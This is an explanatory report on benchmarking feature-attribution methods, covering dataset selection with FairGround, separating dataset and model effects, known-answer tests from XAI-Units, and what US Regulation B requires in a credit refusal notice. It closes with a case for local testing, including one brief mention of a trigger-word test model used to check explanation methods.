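A researcher who picks familiar datasets can't say which new ones the results should apply to. It is better to list the properties that could affect the result and choose datasets that vary in them. For explanations of tabular models, these properties include the number of features, the correlation between them, the share of yes/no columns and how well the features predict the label.

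FairGround, the collection of datasets that Simson and colleagues built for fairness research, is a good example to follow. They annotated each dataset with 35 properties, such as its country and licence, and computed 27 more, such as the share of missing values. They produced their 5,440 models by running seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each of 136 scenarios (pairings of a dataset with sensitive attributes), with five random splits of the data. Besides the unstable rankings, they found that one of the methods that usually ranked well sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

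Few researchers can run a test that large, so Simson and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks small collections of scenarios on which the methods behave as differently as possible. It compares scenarios by how much each fairness method changes accuracy and fairness relative to ordinary logistic regression. Two scenarios have a high correlation if the same methods do well on both. The algorithm starts with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all the others. It keeps adding the scenario with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen, and drops any others from the same dataset. It stops when it reaches a fixed number of scenarios, or when every remaining candidate has an average correlation of zero or more.

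Suppose scenarios A and B have a correlation of 0.8, A and C of −0.2, and B and C of 0.1. The average correlation with the other two scenarios is 0.3 for A, 0.45 for B and −0.05 for C, so the algorithm starts with C and adds A. B's average correlation with those two is 0.45, so the algorithm stops without adding B.

With a limit of five, the algorithm picked two tasks from the US census survey (health insurance and employment) and datasets on heart disease, mortgage applications and police stops in New York. Such variety affects the conclusions. Three of the seven fairness methods never come first on either fairness measure when tested only on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but all seven come first at least once across the full corpus.

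Such a collection is a stress test. The algorithm chose its members because the methods disagree on them, so a method's share of wins there doesn't estimate its share on ordinary datasets. The collections also contain near-duplicates, because FairGround counts versions of a dataset separately. FairGround's 44 datasets come from 22 sources, and the collection that the algorithm builds without a fixed limit has 22 scenarios from only 12 sources, including three versions each of COMPAS and German Credit. A sign test on FairGround should use one version per source.

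### Adapting FairGround to explanations

Most of FairGround's 136 scenarios would be redundant in a test of explanation methods. Many differ only in the sensitive attribute, and choosing sex rather than age doesn't change an ordinary model or its explanations. That would leave 44 datasets, or 22 independent ones. But explanation researchers could bring back some datasets, such as the Pima diabetes data, that Simson and colleagues left out for lack of a clear sensitive attribute.

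An evaluator would need to prepare the data more carefully. By default, FairGround replaces a missing number with the median. An applicant whose income nobody recorded then looks the same as one with a typical income, and SHAP will often give income a score near zero for both. FairGround also splits each categorical variable into several yes/no columns, so measuring how much "housing" mattered requires combining the scores of all the housing columns. If people will read the explanations, the evaluator must also choose the corrected version of German Credit, since FairGround offers the old one as well.

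The selection algorithm could stay the same, but it would need scores for explanation methods, because the datasets on which fairness methods disagree are not necessarily those on which explanation methods disagree.

### Separating the dataset from the model

When the model changes along with the dataset, as in the image comparison by Gevaert and colleagues, an evaluator can't tell which one changed the ranking of the explanation methods. To separate their effects, an evaluation needs to run every type of model on every dataset and apply every measure to each combination. The evaluator can then calculate how much of the variation comes from each factor.

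Here is an invented example with the lead of method A over method B on three datasets and two types of model:

| | Small network | Large network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Dataset 3 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The squared differences between the six leads and their overall average of 0.02 add up to 0.0180. The dataset averages differ from 0.02 by 0.06, 0 and −0.06, and each covers two leads, so the datasets account for 2 × (0.06² + 0.06²) = 0.0144, or 80%. The two network averages each differ from 0.02 by 0.02 and cover three leads, so the type of network accounts for 3 × (0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.0024, or 13%. The remaining 7% comes from particular combinations of network and dataset, such as the large network on dataset 2, or from chance. Training each network several times would separate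 the effect of these combinations from chance.

With these shares, a developer should choose the method by testing it on data like her own, because the data matters more than the size of the network. If the shares were reversed, she could look up results for her type of network and worry less about the data. Three datasets are far too few to estimate such shares well, so a real study would need an interval around each share.

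A full design grows quickly. Training four types of model five times each on twenty datasets produces 400 models. Explaining 200 cases per model with six methods takes 480,000 explanations, and computing the evaluation measures adds further work.

### Baselines, averages and held-back domains

Every combination also needs a baseline of random importance scores, because random scores perform differently across datasets and models. Gevaert and colleagues suggest an edge detector as an alternative baseline for images. This is a harder test, because a method that only outlines objects might easily beat random scores without revealing anything about the model.

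An evaluation should report the results for each dataset separately, because the method with the best average may not be the one that helps most often. For example, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compares five methods of calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often events occur. The methods were tested on 21 kinds of classifier across many tabular datasets. Venn–Abers reduced a standard measure of error the most on average, by 14.2%, against 13.7% for beta calibration. But beta calibration helped more often, in 67% of cases against 63%. A third method, Platt scaling, reduced the error by nearly 10% on average but helped in only half of the cases, which matters to someone with a single model to calibrate.

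The last requirement is to hold back whole domains until the end. Developers tune their methods, for instance by choosing a baseline or an amount of noise, and the setting they choose may have won by chance. Suppose a method is no better than its rival, but its developer tries ten settings on six datasets. Each setting has a 1 in 64 chance of winning on all six. If the settings behave independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (63/64)¹⁰, or about 15%. Testing the chosen setting on domains not used to choose it would expose most of these chance wins. Holding back random rows of each dataset would not expose them, because a setting that happens to suit German Credit will suit its held-back rows too. All versions of a source have to stay on the same side of the split.

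### Tests with known answers

On real data, nobody knows the correct explanation. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses small hand-built neural networks whose computations are known exactly. For a network that computes 2x₁ + x₂, with zero as the baseline, the correct scores for x₁ and x₂ at (3, 1) are 6 and 1. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one function.

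In one test, one feature can cancel the effect of another. In the paper's example, a medical model usually treats a normal temperature as a good sign, but should ignore it if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Another test uses a network that computes a logical OR. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. The table gives the average squared error of the attributions, so lower is better.

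| Method | Cancelling, built by hand | Cancelling, trained | OR, built by hand | OR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME (lasso version) | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Input × gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |

The ranking of the methods differs between hand-built and trained networks, even on the same task. On the cancelling task, integrated gradients has almost twice LIME's error on the hand-built network but about half LIME's error on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation in the hand-built network pushes the gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, but their errors differ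 by at least a factor of eight on each of the cancelling networks.

The main limit of these tests is therefore that a good result on a hand-built network doesn't guarantee a good result on a real one, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Testing trained networks instead brings back some of the original uncertainty, because a trained network may not have learned the intended rule exactly. A method could then lose points for accurately describing what the network did learn. The "correct" scores also assume a baseline, usually zero, which disadvantages methods that use other baselines.

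Tests with known answers are most useful for finding faults. One hand-built network has inputs that can't affect its prediction, so a good method should give them no importance. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the software library Captum, had an error of 62.9 on this test, while every other method had zero. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. On the trained network, the faulty version had an error of 0.002, so testing only trained networks would have missed the fault.

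Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on text, using a small language model they had trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. They compared five explanation methods on two versions of the model, one of which responded to the word more reliably. The methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but the best method scored 1.00 on the more reliable version and only 0.08 on the other. The two versions are closely related, so the ranking might not hold across models that differ more.

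### What a US lender has to explain

A ranking helps only if its measure suits the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for a fault may want every feature the model used, while a radiologist may want one location on a scan. US rules on refusing credit are unusually specific about what an explanation must contain.

These rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that a lender that refuses an application has 30 days to send a notice. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. The regulation, as quoted on a discussion page for bankers, *reg b adverse action*, requires those reasons to be the principal ones and doesn't accept a statement that the applicant failed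 to reach a qualifying score.

An appendix to the regulation, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood in August 2026, adds that the reasons must be the factors the lender actually used. The lender can't just tick the closest item on a standard form. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

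Recent changes have left this duty in place. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew a circular on how the duty applies to complex algorithms in May 2025, but withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation. The agency then amended the regulation itself, effective 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments remove liability for disparate impact, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special-purpose credit programmes. The abstract of the final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists the same three subjects and does not mention the statement of reasons. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations challenged the amendments in court on 29 October.

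For this notice, an explanation method has to find the few factors that counted most against the applicant. A method that ignores signs is unsuitable because it could list a factor that helped. The exact scores matter less, since they don't appear in the notice. The share of the top four harmful factors that the method correctly identifies on models with a known answer would be a suitable measure, and more relevant than the average score on a removal test. The evaluator would also have to check the factor names by hand, because no removal test can detect a wrong code table.

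The lender must also decide whom to compare the applicant with. Suppose the credit score is 2 × income + history, with both inputs on a standard scale, and a refused applicant has 0 for each.

| Compared with | Average income | Average history | Points lost on income | Points lost on history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Approved applicants | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

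The main reason is credit history in the first row and income in the second. Both reasons are faithful to the model, so a lender can't use a benchmark based on one comparison to judge how well a method would do with the other.

Some new methods limit the number of factors from the start. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe a loan applicant whose approval takes six conditions to explain fully. With a limit of two, the explanation keeps only income and the debt-to-income ratio. Among applicants who match on those two conditions, 2% get a different decision, and that percentage measures how much the short explanation leaves out. The same measure could be useful for refusals.

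Other legal duties need different tests. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that an AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. Showing all the data requires good records but not an attribution method. A faithful list of reasons also doesn't show that a factor is fair. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. A notice that correctly names "rental history" as a reason would not reveal whether it was serving as such a proxy.

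Researchers could compare explanations with the reasons lenders give for denying loans. US mortgage data already allow this, but it will be harder for small business loans. According to Steptoe's *CFPB substantially scales back section 1071 small business lending rule*, a 2026 rule drops denial reasons from the data the CFPB will collect on those loans.

### General leaderboards or a fresh test for each use

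Gevaert and colleagues advise developers to test attribution methods for each use instead of relying on results from benchmark datasets. They propose four steps. First, the developer chooses a baseline, such as random scores. Second, she runs a small pilot study to select the measures, keeping those that rank the methods consistently from image to image and dropping redundant ones. Third, she compares every method with the baseline. Finally, she compares the best few with each other, taking into account how much computation each requires.

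In a pilot demonstration on 64 ImageNet pictures, Gevaert and colleagues discarded every measure with a consistency (Krippendorff's alpha) below 0.3. DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM were the leading candidates. LIME and KernelSHAP performed comparably but took much more computation. Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the remaining measures but clearly lost on two, so there was no outright winner. A developer might still reasonably pick Grad-CAM because it needs less computation.

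Rankings of explanation methods often change with the dataset, the model or both, which supports testing methods locally. Local testing is also practical because, when the question concerns one model and one population, the right unit to count is the individual case, and cases are easy to get. If one method gives the better explanation in 60% of cases, about 200 cases give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at p < 0.05. If it does so in 70%, about 50 are enough.

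But a local test can mislead if its measure is flawed, even if that measure gives consistent results. Impact coverage, for instance, is consistent but may simply reward strong contrasts. A company that designs its own test can also choose a measure that favours its preferred method, and outsiders may not be able to check. Many small organisations have nobody with the skills to run such a test. The result also applies only to the model and population tested, so the company has to repeat the work when either changes.

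A public leaderboard spreads the work of evaluation over all its users and lets anyone inspect the method and the data. It can also show that a method rarely beats random scores on any dataset, which a single local test can't. But it takes much more work to set up than a local test. FairGround's first round of experiments alone took 11 hours on a machine with 76 processor cores, and it didn't include any explanations. The more serious weakness is that a single overall score doesn't show which datasets the top-ranked method does badly on, as with Meta-Rank.

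The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a leaderboard can narrow the choice without making it. Manokhin and Grønhaug use their own results this way. They recommend two calibration methods as starting points and then advise testing case by case before deployment. For explanation methods, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what the explanation is for and choose the measure to match, before seeing any scores. For a US credit refusal, this could be the accuracy of the top four harmful factors.
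2. Run tests with known answers on the exact software she plans to use, and repair or drop any method that fails for no good reason.
3. Use published results to pick two or three methods that did well on similar data and similar models, ignoring the overall score if the results for individual datasets contradict it.
4. Compare those methods and a random baseline on about 200 cases from her own model. If the difference is too small to detect, take the cheaper method.
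5. If people will act on the explanations, test whether their decisions improve, since the first four steps can't establish that.
6. Repeat the comparison after retraining the model or when the population changes.

With three methods, the fourth step takes 600 explanations, compared with 480,000 for the full design described above. If developers also published their local results and the properties of their data, each would add an independent dataset to the shared evidence. Lenders and hospitals often can't release their records, but they could release the scores.
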